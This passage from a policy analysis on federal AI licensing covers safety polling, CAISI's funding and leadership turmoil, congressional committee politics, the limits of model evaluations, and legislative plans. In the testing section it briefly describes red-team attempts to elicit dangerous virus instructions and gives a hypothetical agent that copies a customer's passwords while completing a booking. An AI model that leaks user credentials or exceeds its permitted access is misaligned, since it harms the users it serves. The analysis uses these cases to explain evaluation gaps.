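Data centers also divide the parties in Congress more than safety does. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) on five subjects. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97, but the parties' averages were close on safety and regulation. The election replaced many Republicans with Democrats, which by these scores shifts Congress much more on data centers than on safety.

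Other surveys asked about safety directly:

| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | 64% think AI is developing "too fast"; about 8 in 10 call it "extremely" or "very" important that the government keep AI under human control |
| Quinnipiac, reported October 2026 | 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 86% of likely voters want a "guaranteed off switch" for the most powerful systems |
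| Verasight, July 2026 | 89% support independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment; 80% support federal authority to block a risky one |

The first row comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported Quinnipiac's main finding, and the percentage comes from *استطلاع*, published by the Egyptian news site El Balad. The other rows come from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026).

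None of these questions is about whether a developer should need the government's permission to release a model. Verasight's question about review before deployment comes closest, but an independent reviewer might not have the power to refuse a release. Support fell by nine points in Verasight's other question, which gave the government that power. Quinnipiac's question is more useful than most because it mentioned a downside. In the same poll, 30 percent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until someone could assess its safety and 47 percent wanted to slow it down, while 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China.

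Such broad support would help a licensing bill, but it may not be very deep. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56 percent said they did not know enough to answer, 30 percent chose the government, and 14 percent chose Anthropic.

### Who would read the applications

In 1938 Congress gave the new power to an agency that already employed chemists and inspectors. The nearest equivalent for AI is CAISI, which the administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence this autumn. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, the Associated Press reported.

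Neil Chilson counted six new models in three months this spring, a rate of 24 a year. If CAISI spent its entire budget reviewing them, it would have about $417,000 per model, while a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

Congress has started to address funding. In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte to write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. He admitted that nobody yet knew the right budget or number of experts. A licensing law could charge applicants for reviews, as drug law has since 1992, but the agency would need staff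 before the first fees arrived.

CAISI's leadership is a more immediate problem. In April, the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation for the resignation. The head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI also stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

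In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Supporters think the move could bring CAISI more attention and money, but critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or suppress its findings. Such interference would be a serious weakness in a licensing agency, because its reviewers must be able to approve or refuse a license regardless of whether the president likes the company. Kelsey could hold up thalidomide despite pressure from its manufacturer partly because her superiors at the FDA let her.

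CAISI also depends on developers for access, as do private evaluators. The large AI companies can limit what outside firms see and stop using them. Congress could fix this by requiring developers to provide access, which is one reason the Senate's dispute over government and private testers matters.

Work on AI in Congress is also spread across many committees, and Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants a select committee to bring it together. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first, and Sanders did not endorse the idea, WFTV reported. Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but on December 1 he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Schumer, who has not taken a position. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, as of October had not ruled out a select panel, but some incoming chairs have lobbied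 against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. A select committee could agree on one bill more easily than six standing committees could, provided the House or Senate gave it the power to write legislation.

### What a test can prove

A licensing agency also needs a standard for granting or refusing a license. Current evaluations are better at supporting a refusal than an approval. If testers get Heron to produce working instructions for a dangerous virus, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, Heron may be safe or they may have asked in the wrong way.

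Even a large and clean set of results leaves some doubt. Suppose testers ask Heron for such help 3,000 times and it refuses every time. By a standard statistical rule, if there are no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. For Heron, that is 0.1 percent, so if users made 100,000 similar requests a year, it could still help with 100 of them. The true figure could be higher because real attackers would also try methods the testers had not thought of.

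Agents are harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, an early critic of licensing, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act. Older methods check only the final result, so an agent that booked the right flight would pass even if it copied a customer's passwords along the way. An evaluator would have to examine every step to catch this.

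Even with better tests, a licensing agency would have to decide how much danger is acceptable. It would need a rule for a model whose dangerous output weaker models could match, as Anthropic said was true of Fable 5. It would also need to decide whether medical benefits can outweigh some risk from viruses. The 2023 proposals differed on this.

Congress does not have to settle all this in advance. The 1938 act required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" and left the FDA to work out what that meant. Congress did not require well-controlled studies of effectiveness until 1962. An agreed standard is therefore less necessary for passing a licensing law than for running the licensing system well. But a vague standard is riskier for AI now than it was for drugs in 1938, because the courts trust agencies less and the administration has already punished one developer.

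### Plans for the next Congress

Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on AI's risks to national security, workers and consumers, but did not mention licensing. The Associated Press reported in November that House Democrats' plans for their first 100 days begin with Medicaid, health insurance tax credits and investigations of Trump.

A few incoming or returning members of Congress want something close to a license. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, has proposed an independent AI safety agency and a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy "unauthorized systems."

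An October essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, asked Congress to act within 100 days and made the unusual proposal that a frontier developer should need a license before selling shares to the public. To get one, it would have to accept independent evaluation before deployment, an authority that could halt its work, and compensation funds. The essay argued that once pension funds own these companies, millions of investors will have a reason to oppose any slowdown. The requirement would also cover frontier work at companies that are already public, but a developer could apparently avoid it by staying private.

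More of the stated plans involve audits, incident reports or the power to stop particular models. Hickenlooper's priorities include "robust third-party evaluation requirements." Scott Wiener wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for violations. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory incident reports and government authority to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk."

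Audits or a power to block individual models may well have a better chance of becoming law than a license. Thune and Cruz have already negotiated over a blocking power, so they could supply two of the four Republican votes needed in the Senate. It would require fewer staff than a license, and it suits the available tests because officials would have to show that one model was dangerous instead of certifying that every model was safe. Audits would require even less government work, because private firms do most of the auditing.

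Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Such bills are milder than licensing but would face the same veto, and preemption could still divide their supporters. Politico reported that Trahan may advance her rewritten FRONTIER Act without Obernolte. The bill could pass the House with only Democratic votes but would be four votes short in the Senate.
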